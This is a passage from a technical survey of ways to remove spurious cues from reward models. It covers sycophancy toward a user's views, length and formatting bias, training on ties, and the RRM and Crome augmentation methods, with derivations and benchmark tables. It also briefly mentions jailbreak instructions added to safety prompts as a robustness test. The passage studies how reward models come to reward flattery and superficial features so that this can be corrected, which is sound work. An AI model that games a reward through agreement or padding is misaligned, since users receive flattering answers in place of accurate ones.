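The correct answer's score is higher when the user disagrees with it, but only because $c(x)$ is 2 points higher for the second prompt. A developer who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that the reward model prefers to contradict users. The constant cancels in the margin, which falls by 1.50 when the opinion changes. This drop is exactly $2b$, so the margin stays the same only if the bonus is zero. A penalty on the squared differences between scores would equal $1.25^2 + 2.75^2 = 9.1$, and 8 of that would come from the constants, so training would mostly adjust numbers that don't affect any ranking.

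Shapira and colleagues also center scores within each prompt before comparing them. They had a model write 64 answers that endorsed a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. For about 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They also show that only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create this gap.

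The training set should therefore contain such comparisons in pairs that share the same correct and wrong answers. The user believes the correct answer in one prompt and doesn't in the other, but the correct answer wins in both. The winner then agrees with the user exactly half the time, so agreement doesn't help predict the label. This is the balanced design from the last row of the earlier weights table. It also keeps the reward for agreeing with a user who is right, which Fein and colleagues' probe removal often destroyed.

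The answers must not mention the user's view, because "You're right" would make sense under only one of the prompts. The rewritten prompt must change only the opinion. If the user adds a measurement or a quotation, the best answer may change, and then the margin should change too. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates opinion from evidence in data for training a policy. For each question, a model writes an opinion, its negation, and a context supporting each. The simulated user always insists on the original opinion, while the context supports either that opinion or its negation. A good answer follows the context in both cases.

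Questions without a right answer have to be handled differently, because neither answer should be preferred. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), an earlier paper on training language models directly, avoids such questions by building its data from public language tasks with known answers. It trains the model to treat a statement's truth as independent of the user's opinion.

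### When a rewrite changes more than the cue

Adding a cue can easily add content too. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user says that a model's expected accuracy is about 70%, varying by about 2 percentage points between runs, and asks what to expect. The original answer is "around 70%". To include the cue of precise uncertainty, the rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to this estimate. Nothing in the prompt supports that figure, so the rewrite is less accurate. Mentioning the 2-point variation instead would have made it more useful than the original.

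The harm from a change in quality depends on the kind of pair. In an opposed pair, a rewrite that makes the rejected answer worse leaves the label correct, but the pair becomes less informative about the cue. The label becomes wrong only if the rewrite makes the rejected answer better than the preferred one. A matched pair fails if the supposedly worse answer is no worse, as may have happened with Kim and colleagues' elaborations.

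The rewriting model also leaves its own style in the text. GPT-4o wrote the rejected answer in every pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues created, and GPT-4 or Claude wrote every rejected answer in Park and colleagues' OffsetBias. A reward model can lower its loss on these pairs by learning to give lower scores to those models' style. Park and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting GPT-4's style may explain part of their improvement. A developer could test the off-topic pairs for this problem by training a small classifier to identify the rejected answer without seeing the prompt. Each answer is a reasonable reply to some instruction, so success would mean that the classifier can recognize rejected answers by their style.

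Bharadwaj and colleagues' test partly rules this out for their own results. GPT-4o rewrote both answers in every test pair, so a general dislike of GPT-4o's writing could not have produced the change. But the same instructions produced the exaggerated answers in training and in testing, so the reward models may have learned how GPT-4o pads or complicates a text when told to. Tests with cues written by people or by a different model would show whether the correction extends beyond GPT-4o's versions of the cues.

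Having one model rewrite both answers removes the difference in authorship from the training data too. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which concerns automated judges, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct adds a cue such as fake academic citations to wrong answers and rewrites correct answers as casual, hedged or unformatted. Because the cue appears only in the wrong answers, a reward model trained only on such pairs could learn to penalize all citations. Half of the pairs should therefore have the cue in the correct answer, with real citations.

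An independent quality check, like the one by DeepSeek-R1, catches rewrites that change the meaning, but the checking model may have its own biases. If it also favors longer answers, it will tend to accept a padded rewrite that is slightly worse than the original. This error matters most for pairs labeled as ties, because any difference in quality makes the label wrong.

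## Training on pairs labelled as equally good

Developers often discard pairs whose answers seem about equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) quotes Llama 3's developers, who ran DPO on pairs with a clearly better answer and dropped "samples with similar responses". Those pairs could be useful if training doesn't always treat the same answer as the winner.

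### The tie loss

Let $m$ be the margin between the two answers in a tie. The tie loss is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses for the two possible winners:

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \sigma(m) - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{m}{2}\big).$$

The derivative is zero when the margin is zero, so a tie has no effect on a model that already scores the two answers equally. As the margin grows, the tie pushes the scores together more strongly. The derivative is 0.12 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.38 at a margin of 2, and it approaches 0.5 for large margins.

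A developer can get the same average effect from the ordinary loss by flipping a coin to choose the winner. Suppose the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher. If the coin picks the longer answer, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the margin up with a force of 0.12. If it picks the shorter one, the loss pushes the margin down with a force of 0.88. The average is a downward push of 0.38, the same as in the tie loss, because the loss pushes harder when the label contradicts the model's ranking than when it matches.

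Picking the winner of each tie by coin flip adds some noise. Among 500 ties, the number of wins for the longer answer will typically differ from 250 by about 11. Including every tie twice, once with each answer as the winner, removes this imbalance. Always naming the same kind of answer as the winner would create a new bias.

Another approach adds a tie to the probability model as a third outcome. In Rao and Kupper's version, an answer wins with probability $\sigma(m-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a threshold, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The loss on a tie is then $-\log\sigma(m-\delta) - \log\sigma(-m-\delta)$ plus a constant, which also has its minimum at a margin of zero. Chen and colleagues found that labeled ties lowered task performance in translation and summarization when added to ordinary DPO, but not when added to DPO variants that model ties in this way. They did not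 measure reliance on a cue, but their result is a reason to check general quality after adding near-equal pairs as ordinary preferences.

### How far ties shrink a cue's weight

In the two-feature example, take the raters who like length at equal quality, so that winners lead losers by 0.2 on length. Now add $k$ ties for every ordinary pair, each differing by one unit of length and in nothing else. The ties add $k$ to the second moment of the length differences. They add nothing to the average differences, because each answer wins half the time, and nothing to the cross-moment, because core quality is equal. The linearized equations become

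$$\theta_c + 0.3\,\theta_s = 0.6, \qquad 0.3\,\theta_c + (1+k)\,\theta_s = 0.4,$$

and the length weight is $\theta_s = 0.22/(0.91+k)$.

| Ties per ordinary pair | Length weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

Ties shrink the weight on length but never remove it, because the ordinary pairs were labelled by raters who prefer longer responses, and those pairs still push the weight up. Increasing the length difference within ties helps more than adding ties. A set of $k$ ties that each differ by $d$ units adds $kd^2$, so one tie with a three-unit difference has the same effect as nine with a one-unit difference.

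Unlike an opposed pair, a tie stops changing the cue's weight once the weight reaches zero. Ties also move negative weights towards zero, so if length balancing had left a penalty of −0.20, the same ties would shrink it.

The core weight rises towards 0.60, above the 0.53 that the raters place on quality. Better answers in the ordinary pairs tend to be longer, so when a weight on length can't be used to fit the raters' preference for long answers, raising the weight on quality fits part of it instead. With a single core feature, this only increases the scale of the reward, but with several it can change their relative weights. For example, if thoroughness correlates with length and accuracy doesn't, part of the old reward for length will reappear as extra reward for thoroughness.

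Ties work best when nothing in the ordinary data conflicts with them. In the small reward-learning example by Moya and colleagues, the ordinary pairs determined only the sum of a core weight and a cue weight. Ties on the cue can therefore bring the cue weight to zero and raise the core weight to the full sum without worsening the fit to the ordinary pairs.

### The tie-training theorem

Moya and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of core features and cues. They assume that the score is linear in the features, that margins are small enough for the linear approximation, that the two answers in a tie have identical core features, and that a coin flip picks the winner. Let $\Sigma_{ss}$ be the matrix of second moments of the cue differences in the ordinary data, and $\Sigma_{ss}^{\text{mix}}$ the same matrix after adding ties. The theorem says that the cue weights before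 and after, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_s^{\text{mix}}$, satisfy

$$\big\|\theta_s^{\text{mix}}\big\|_{\Sigma_{ss}^{\text{mix}}} \le \big\|\theta_s\big\|_{\Sigma_{ss}}, \qquad \|v\|_A = \sqrt{v^\top A v}.$$

Each side is the root-mean-square contribution of the cues to the margin on the corresponding training data. If core features behave the same way at deployment, the ties also limit how much a change in the cues can hurt performance, at least to first order.

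A corollary gives the size of the reduction. Suppose the cue differences are uncorrelated, with variance $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in ties, and that ordinary pairs make up a share $\alpha$ of the training set. The cue weights then shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

The proof also assumes, roughly, that adding ties does not strengthen the ordinary data's pull towards the cues. This always holds with a single cue, because the ties change only the denominator of the cue's weight, as in the example above.

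With several cues, the theorem limits their combined contribution, but an individual cue can still gain weight. Suppose raters give length a weight of 0.24 and ignore bullet points, but longer answers tend to have more bullets, with a cross-moment of 0.5. Suppose also that neither cue correlates with quality. After adding nine ties per ordinary pair that differ only in length, the linearized equations give length a weight of 0.02 and bullets a weight of 0.11, because the reward model now uses bullets as a stand-in for length. If the ties vary both cues independently, the weights are 0.02 and 0.01. A developer should therefore vary all related cues in the ties, even those the reward model wasn't biased toward at first.

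### Tests on simulated data and hotel choices

In simulations with linear models, Moya and colleagues used ties whose cue variance was five times that of ordinary pairs. At that variance, the formula predicts that making 30% of the pairs ties would cut the cue weights to about a third of their size, and making 50% ties would cut them to a sixth. The trained models closely followed the predicted curve. Ties that differed slightly in quality worked almost as well, although the cue differences in that test had 50 times the variance of the quality differences.

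They also added ties when training the small neural network whose accuracy had stayed near 25% when the relation between cues and quality reversed. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy on the reversed test rose to about 70%. Ties helped only in larger training sets, because sampling error dominates in small ones. The network still relied on the cues. Its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher when the cues agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it, compared with 70 points without ties.

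In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, chooses between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine which hotel is better. Seven other attributes, such as street number, lobby size and number of employees, don't matter, but they correlate almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO, using either no ties or 30% ties in the data, and then changed the relation between these seven attributes and quality.

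| Training data | Relation as in training | Attributes unrelated to quality | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ties whose attributes follow the small remaining quality difference | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Ties with the largest possible contrast in attributes | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The tie-trained models were trained on about 2,100 more pairs than the first model, and no control model was trained with the same number of extra ordinary pairs. The models in the last two rows were trained on equal numbers of ties, so the 9.8-point difference between them on the reversed test comes from the kind of tie. In a separate sweep, the first ties helped most, with accuracy on the reversed test rising from 64.1% to 75.5% with 10% ties and to 86.4% with 50%.

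The ties did not make the model ignore the seven attributes, or it would have scored about the same in all three columns. The reversed test understates how much the model still relies on them. Because the attributes track quality so closely, a modest weight on them shrinks the better hotel's margin when the relation reverses, but the model still ranks most hotels correctly. When the attributes are unrelated to quality, they add random errors. The middle column is therefore a better measure of the remaining reliance, and there the strongest ties raised the score by 8.9 points.

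### Choosing which ties to train on

Because a tie with a margin of zero has no effect, some ties in a collection must be more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) describe a way to pick the most useful ones. They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone, use it to rank the available ties, and then train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the top-ranked ties.

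Their first ranking estimates each tie's *influence*. They measure reliance on the cues by the mean squared contribution that the cues make to the margin, $E = \mathbb{E}[(\theta_s^\top\Delta_s)^2]$, and ask how much $E$ would fall if training gave tie $j$ a little weight. For $N$ ordinary pairs the answer is

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j\big\rangle,$$

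where $m_j$ is the tie's margin, $d_j$ is the difference in cues between its two answers, and $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the cue weights once the core weights have readjusted. The hyperbolic tangent gives the strength of the push, as in the tie loss. The other factor gives its direction, which can be wrong, so some ties increase the model's reliance on the cues.

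When ties get small weights, their influences add up, so the best set of 500 ties is the 500 with the highest influence. In a linear simulation, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. Adding influences is less reliable when ties get full weight, because training on one tie also shrinks the margins of similar ones.

Computing influence for a language model is demanding because it requires a gradient for every tie, an approximation to the curvature of the loss, and a separate set of ties for measuring reliance. The second ranking needs only the margins. If the cue differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variances and correlations as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m_j\tanh(m_j/2)$, which grows with the size of the margin, whichever answer leads. A tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected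 influence of one with a margin of 0.5. The method that takes less computation is therefore to score both answers in every tie and keep the pairs with the largest margins.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested both rankings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 available ties. One task is a new version of the hotel test, in which they made ties by replacing a hotel's seven irrelevant attributes with another hotel's. The other task uses pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, usually more into the safe one, and made ties by deleting every diamond from the safe answer.

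Training on the 500 ties with the largest margins gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. A model could also do well on a reversed test by learning to prefer hotels with worse attributes or answers with fewer emojis, so two further measures are useful. One is accuracy when the cue is unrelated to quality. The other is the mean squared margin on held-out ties, which is zero for a model that ignores the cue.

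| Task and measure | No ties | 500 random | 500 largest margin | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, accuracy with unrelated cues | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, squared margin on ties | 27.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Emojis, accuracy with unrelated cues | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, squared margin on ties | 20.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Both measures improve along with accuracy on the reversed test, so the models mostly stopped using the cue rather than learning the opposite preference. The influence ranking did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on emojis, so the ranking that takes less compute is the sensible default. Selected ties also did better than random ones in a repeat on Qwen3-4B, with a single run per setting. When the cue still predicted quality as in training, using all 2,000 ties did not lower Llama's accuracy on hotels but lowered it on emojis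 from 96.1% to 92.6%.

Ties worked less well when they were used to continue training the first model than when training started afresh. Continuing with all 2,000 hotel ties raised accuracy with unrelated cues to 86.9%, but the squared margin on ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8. The same happened with emojis. Further training may have enlarged every margin, increasing quality's contribution relative to the cue's without making the cue's contribution smaller.

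Selecting ties saves a modest amount of computation. Using 500 of the 2,000 ties reduces the final training set from 7,000 pairs to 5,500, but ranking the ties first requires training a model on 5,000 pairs. Selection saves computation mainly when the developer already has that model, for example when correcting a bias found in a finished reward model.

### Who can certify that two answers are equally good?

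In these experiments, the paired items were certain or almost certain to be equally good, because a formula set each hotel's value and deleting the diamonds left the wording unchanged. Neither tie-training paper tests length, flattery or agreement with the user in ordinary preference data, where someone has to judge whether two different texts are equally good.

Mistakes in that judgment affect what the reward model learns. The table below uses the two-feature example again, with nine ties per ordinary pair. In each tie, one answer is one unit longer than the other, and the rows differ in what else separates the answers.

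| What the supposed ties contain | Length weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| The longer answer is better by 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| The longer answer is worse by 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| The longer answer is worse by 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Either answer is better by 1, at random | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The second row could arise when a rewriting model adds useful content while lengthening an answer. The equal label gives no credit for that content, so the reward model learns to penalize length. In the last row, the errors have no consistent direction, but the model learns from them that quality hardly matters. The length weight falls, but it rises relative to the core weight, from less than half of it before any ties were added to about two-thirds.

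In the third and fourth rows, the evaluator likes length and therefore calls two answers equal when the longer one is slightly worse. In the fourth row, the evaluator likes length as much as the raters who labeled the ordinary pairs do. The ties then change nothing, because a reward model trained on those raters' labels already gives the two answers the same score. So the near-equal pairs that developers now discard can't correct a reward model's preference for length if the raters themselves favor length. Such pairs could still help with a cue that the raters ignore and that the reward model learned only because too few comparisons separated it from quality.

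*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) recommends collecting pairs of equal true value and training on them with random or two-way labels. A reader of the post objected that nobody has direct access to true value. If a quick judgment of how good an answer looks correlates at 0.8 with its real quality, and a slow, careful judgment correlates at 0.95 and makes much the same kinds of errors, a developer can still only collect answers that tie on the careful judgment. Thornley et al. accepted this in their reply. Tie training can't make a model better than the best available evaluation, but it can reduce the weight the model gives to features that impress a quick judge but not a careful one.

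The third row of the table shows the same limit. Its evaluator treats one unit of length as worth 0.1 units of quality, and as ties are added, the value the reward model gives a unit of length falls from 0.46 towards 0.1. This is still a large improvement, but it depends on putting more effort into the ties than into the ordinary labels, which is practical if a few hundred ties are enough.

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a small bias can decide which one a rater prefers. At exactly equal quality, the raters in the example would prefer an answer that is one unit longer 56% of the time, so their labels would reinforce the preference for length. Choosing the label by coin flip avoids this, though it discards a careful evaluator's judgment of which answer is slightly better.

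Selecting ties by margin makes it more important to check carefully that the two answers are equally good. A large margin may mean that the reward model relies heavily on the cue, or that one answer really is better and the model correctly scores it higher. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate ties are false, and their margins have a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the true ties. About half of the 100 pairs with the largest margins will then be false ties. The hotel and emoji tests could not show this problem because their pairs were constructed to be true ties. A developer working with rewritten text should check the selected pairs again before training on them.

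In these tests, the researchers also constructed and ranked the ties starting from a cue they already knew. Researchers can make supposed ties without naming a cue by pairing two answers written for other prompts, but such answers usually differ in content as well, so the tie-training theorem does not cover them.

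## Augmenting the data without naming the cues

The counterfactual pairs and ties described so far require a developer to know which cue to change. Two methods work without that knowledge. RRM moves answers between prompts, so that properties of the answer alone predict the label less well. Crome has a language model list the qualities that make an answer good, then rewrites answers to change those qualities.

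### Moving answers between prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds new comparisons entirely from answers already in the dataset. An answer counts as on-topic for the prompt it was written for and off-topic for every other. Two on-topic answers keep their original label, an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic answers tie.

A toy dataset with three prompts shows the effect:

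| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the capital of Australia? | W1: "**Canberra.**" | L1: "Sydney." |
| 2. Who wrote *Emma*? | W2: "**Jane Austen.**" | L2: "Charles Dickens." |
| 3. How many legs does a spider have? | W3: "**Eight.**" | L3: "Six." |

Every preferred answer is in bold, so a reward model could fit these labels by preferring bold text. The six answers make 15 pairs under prompt 1:

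| Pairs under prompt 1 | Label | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| W1–L1 (original) | W1 wins | Bold beats plain |
| W1–L2, W1–L3 | W1 wins | Bold beats plain |
| L1–W2, L1–W3 | L1 wins | Plain beats bold |
| W1–W2, W1–W3 | W1 wins | Both bold |
| L1–L2, L1–L3 | L1 wins | Both plain |
| W2–L2, W2–L3, L2–W3, W3–L3 | Tie | One bold, one plain |
| W2–W3, L2–L3 | Tie | Same style |

Prompts 2 and 3 each give another 15 comparisons, for a total of 45: the 3 original pairs, 24 between an on-topic and an off-topic answer, and 18 ties. Bold text always won in the original pairs. In the new comparisons that have a winner, bold and plain text beat each other equally often.

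In a large dataset, RRM pairs each prompt with the answers to two other prompts, picked by shuffling, which adds 14 comparisons for every original pair. Each answer wins four of the new comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. The winners and losers in these comparisons therefore match on average in length, amount of bold text and every other property of the text alone, so RRM doesn't require a list of cues.

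It also means wrong answers win as often as right ones. For example, "Sydney" beats "Jane Austen" under prompt 1, because under the rules even a rejected answer counts as an acceptable reply to its own prompt.

### The causal graph

Liu and colleagues justify the rules with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal $S$, which measures how much better one answer serves the prompt. The two answers alone determine an artifact $A$, such as a difference in length or formatting. $S$ affects the preference label $C$, and $A$ may affect it too.

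Ordinary preference data can't always show whether that arrow exists. If $S$ and $A$ always change together, as the core feature and the cue did in Moya and colleagues' small example, the data fit either graph.

If there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$, then $A$ and $C$ are independent given the two answers, and also independent given $S$. The new comparisons imitate these conditions by keeping two answers fixed while changing the prompt, and by keeping an on-topic winner fixed while changing the off-topic loser. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the original and new comparisons together removes the arrow.

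That claim is too strong. The first condition holds for a cue like length whether or not raters care about it, because anyone who knows both texts also knows their lengths. The second can still fail in the original pairs, which remain in the training set with any bias their raters had. The new comparisons weaken the link between artifact and label across the whole training set but don't remove it.

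### Filtering and RewardBench results

Most off-topic answers are easy to recognize. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 pairs, ran it on a random half of the new comparisons, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This meant the model gave the right answer a probability of 80% or less or, in a tie, gave one answer at least 70%. About 1.7 million of 4.9 million comparisons met this threshold, bringing the training set to 2.4 million.

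The filter also upsets the exact balance between winners and losers. If the first model scores long answers too highly, it makes more mistakes when a short on-topic answer faces a long off-topic one, so the filter keeps more of those comparisons. In effect, the filter selects opposed pairs for the cues the first model relied on. The preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time in the original data, but in the filtered mixture preferred answers are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones. RRM could therefore overshoot, as training on other opposed pairs does.

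The reward models here are *pairwise*. They read the prompt and both answers together and return the probability that the first answer is better, instead of scoring each answer separately. Liu and colleagues trained them from two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open language model:

| RewardBench category | 9B, ordinary | 9B, RRM | 2B, ordinary | 2B, RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% | 96.49% | 97.21% |
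| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% | 42.54% | 49.01% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% | 72.70% | 72.71% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% | 72.30% | 70.08% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% | 71.01% | 72.25% |

Scores on Chat Hard improved most. As with OffsetBias, part of the gain may come from training on similar pairs, since RRM trains the model to reject answers to other prompts. The RRM models also had over three times as much training data, and the comparison does not control for that.

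Reasoning scores fell at both sizes. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because artifacts matter less in math and code. Another likely reason is that, after augmentation, correctness didn't affect the label in about 70% of the training comparisons. A wrong solution to the given problem is preferred to any solution to another problem, and two off-topic solutions tie even if only one of them is right.

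A later test fits this explanation. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* retrained RRM on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench 2. On Focus, which tests whether a reward model recognizes good on-topic answers, RRM scored 75.2%, compared with 58.6% for an ordinary model. On Factuality, it scored 55.8%, compared with 58.7%. Off-topic comparisons seem to teach relevance well but finer distinctions poorly. However, the drop in Reasoning did not recur in this retraining, and the pairwise model's accuracy there rose by 1.4 points.

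### Cues that depend on the prompt

RRM defines an artifact as something that depends only on the answers, which excludes agreement with the user. In its causal graph, agreement belongs to the contextual signal $S$, which the reward model is supposed to learn. Suppose the user in prompt 1 had added "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and raters who like agreement had preferred "Sydney" to "Canberra". Under prompt 2, neither answer agrees or disagrees with the user, so labeling them a tie doesn't train the model to ignore agreement. Under prompt 1, both answers beat every off-topic one. None of the new comparisons is between an agreeing answer and a disagreeing one, so they don't remove the reward for agreement.

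Refusals cause the opposite problem, because the same refusal can be right for many prompts. If two prompts ask for help with a crime, a refusal written for one is also a good answer to the other. Under the rules, it still counts as off-topic and loses to an answer that helps with the crime. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe answer can be labeled the winner or tied with a safe one, and suggest filtering with a separate safety model. Safety accuracy rose in their 9B model. In the retraining on UltraFeedback, it fell from 77.5% to 74.7% for the pairwise model but rose from 69.3% to 73.1% for a Bradley-Terry model.

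### Crome: rewriting quality instead of the cue

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, makes finer comparisons between on-topic answers. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the two original answers to list five attributes that should decide their quality. It then worsens the preferred answer and improves the rejected one, one attribute at a time, and is instructed to change nothing else. Crome labels each original as better than its worsened version and each improved version as better than its original.

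In one example, the prompt is a request for a table of two causes of global warming. The model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It worsens accuracy by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and completeness by leaving the descriptions in the table blank. A language model then checks each rewrite and passes or fails it.

The rewrites are meant to produce pairs that differ only in quality, but changing quality often changes other properties too. For instance, a more complete answer is usually longer. Crome therefore also takes these pairs and the original ones, attaches an unrelated prompt to each, and labels the two answers a tie. Two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play might appear under a question about serial cables, where neither deserves any reward. This trains the reward model not to reward the extra length that came with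 the improvement, at least under that prompt.

The combined loss adds the tie loss to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{original, rewritten}} \log\sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. The June 2025 version prints the tie term with the wrong sign, and the 2026 conference version repeats the mistake. Minimizing the printed formula would push tied answers apart without limit. The surrounding text says that the term should bring their margin towards zero, so this is presumably a misprint.

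Crome starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and generates roughly ten rewrites and ten ties for each. It then applies the same 0.2 filter as RRM, which keeps only about one new comparison in eight. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. Like selecting ties by margin, this filter tends to keep the mislabeled comparisons. If 3% of the new comparisons were mislabeled and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about a quarter of the new comparisons that remain.

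### The theorem and its assumptions

The June 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* includes a theorem on why changing only quality can protect against cues that nobody has listed. Suppose every attribute is either present or absent, and the true reward depends only on $k$ quality attributes and their pairwise combinations. The learned reward may also use $\ell$ cues. Fitting it to $m$ ideal rewrites, with a limit on the total size of the weights, gives an error of roughly

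$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \;\lesssim\; \|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right),$$

where $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true weights outside the largest few. The number of cues enters only through a logarithm. With five quality attributes, going from 100 cues to 10,000 about doubles the number of rewrites needed to keep the last term the same.

The theorem assumes that each rewrite changes one quality attribute and holds the others fixed, and that no cue is a consequence of quality. The two answers in each pair then have identical cues, so a cue's weight has no effect on the margin, and the limit on the size of the weights keeps it at zero. Actual training also includes the original preference pairs, which do affect that weight.

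The paper's appendix contradicts the assumption about consequences. It describes cues that change when quality changes and gives them as the reason for adding ties. In the two-feature example, matched pairs that made up a quarter of the training set cut the length weight from 0.24 to 0.12. If the better answer in each of those pairs is also half a unit longer, the weight rises to 0.32 instead. Adding one tie per rewrite, made from the same two answers, lowers it only to 0.29, because a tie has little effect when the answers are close in length. Ties made from original pairs, which differ more in length, would help more.

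The rewrites aren't ideal counterfactuals either. In the global-warming example, the version rewritten to be less concise adds a correct explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, but also a false claim that clearing trees causes warming by reflecting more sunlight, which would have a cooling effect. The rewrite passed the check even though its accuracy and completeness had also changed. The June version describes its assumptions as idealized, and the conference version drops the theorem.

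### Crome's reward-model results

The researchers trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback from three base models. The Gemma-2-9B figures are averages over three runs:

| Base model and type | RewardBench average: ordinary / RRM / Crome | Chat Hard: ordinary / RRM / Crome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 / 82.54 / 87.84 | 63.64 / 71.05 / 72.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14 / 83.46 / 85.46 | 58.85 / 69.15 / 65.83 |
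| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 / 82.04 / 83.15 | 52.85 / 64.80 / 61.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73 / 78.20 / 80.81 | 46.27 / 59.65 / 58.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 / 66.23 / 70.69 | 33.33 / 43.75 / 50.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.52 / 66.95 / 72.45 | 38.27 / 49.34 / 53.62 |

Crome has the best average in all six rows, but it scores below RRM on Chat Hard in three of them. Most of its lead comes from other categories. For the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model, it beats RRM by 12.4 points on Safety and 7.1 on Reasoning.

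Crome's lead over RRM isn't explained by more training data. Giving RRM 25% or 50% more ordinary preference pairs left its average near 82.6%, while Crome reached about 86% even with a third less data. The lead is smaller in other tests. On RewardBench 2, Crome scored 63.6% and RRM 62.0%. When both methods started from 20,000 pairs of the better-curated Skywork data, Crome led by 1.8 points on RewardBench.

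Crome seems to reduce length bias considerably. On 1,105 RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one, the ordinary model scored 65.3%, RRM 68.6% and Crome 83.1%. Crome's accuracy was the same when the gap was at least 100 tokens. Some of these pairs probably come from the Safety category, where the right answer is often a brief refusal, so part of the gain may reflect better judgment of harmful requests.

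*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also tests robustness on a version of reWordBench, rebuilt with 23 text changes because the original data wasn't public. Among the pairwise Gemma-2-9B models, the ordinary one averaged 60.0% accuracy, RRM 64.7% and Crome 72.7%.

This overstates the gain in robustness. In one run, Crome beat RRM by an average of 9.1 points across 23 changes, but about 60% of the total gain came from three changes that add a jailbreak instruction to a safety prompt, where Crome led by 28 to 51 points. Its average lead on the other 20 changes was 4.1 points, no more than its lead on unaltered RewardBench pairs. Crome scored 31 points below RRM when the change appended the other answer's code to each program.

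A better measure of robustness is the share of accuracy a model loses when the text changes. The ordinary pairwise model lost 21.8% of its RewardBench accuracy, RRM 21.5% and Crome 19.8%. The Bradley-Terry versions lost 19.8%, 20.8% and 18.8%, respectively. Crome is a more accurate reward model but only slightly less sensitive to these changes, and RRM is about as sensitive as an ordinary model.

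### Do ties with irrelevant prompts remove the bias?

Ties with irrelevant prompts are easy to make and nearly certain to be true ties, since neither answer is useful. It's less clear that what the model learns from them carries over to relevant prompts. In the linear two-feature example it must carry over, because length has the same weight for every prompt. Adding six ties per ordinary pair, the ratio in RRM before filtering, would cut that weight from 0.24 to 0.03.

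A neural network can treat the two situations differently. Let $t$ be 1 for an on-topic answer and 0 for an off-topic one, and suppose the reward is

$$r(x,y) = t\,(a + q + b\,s),$$

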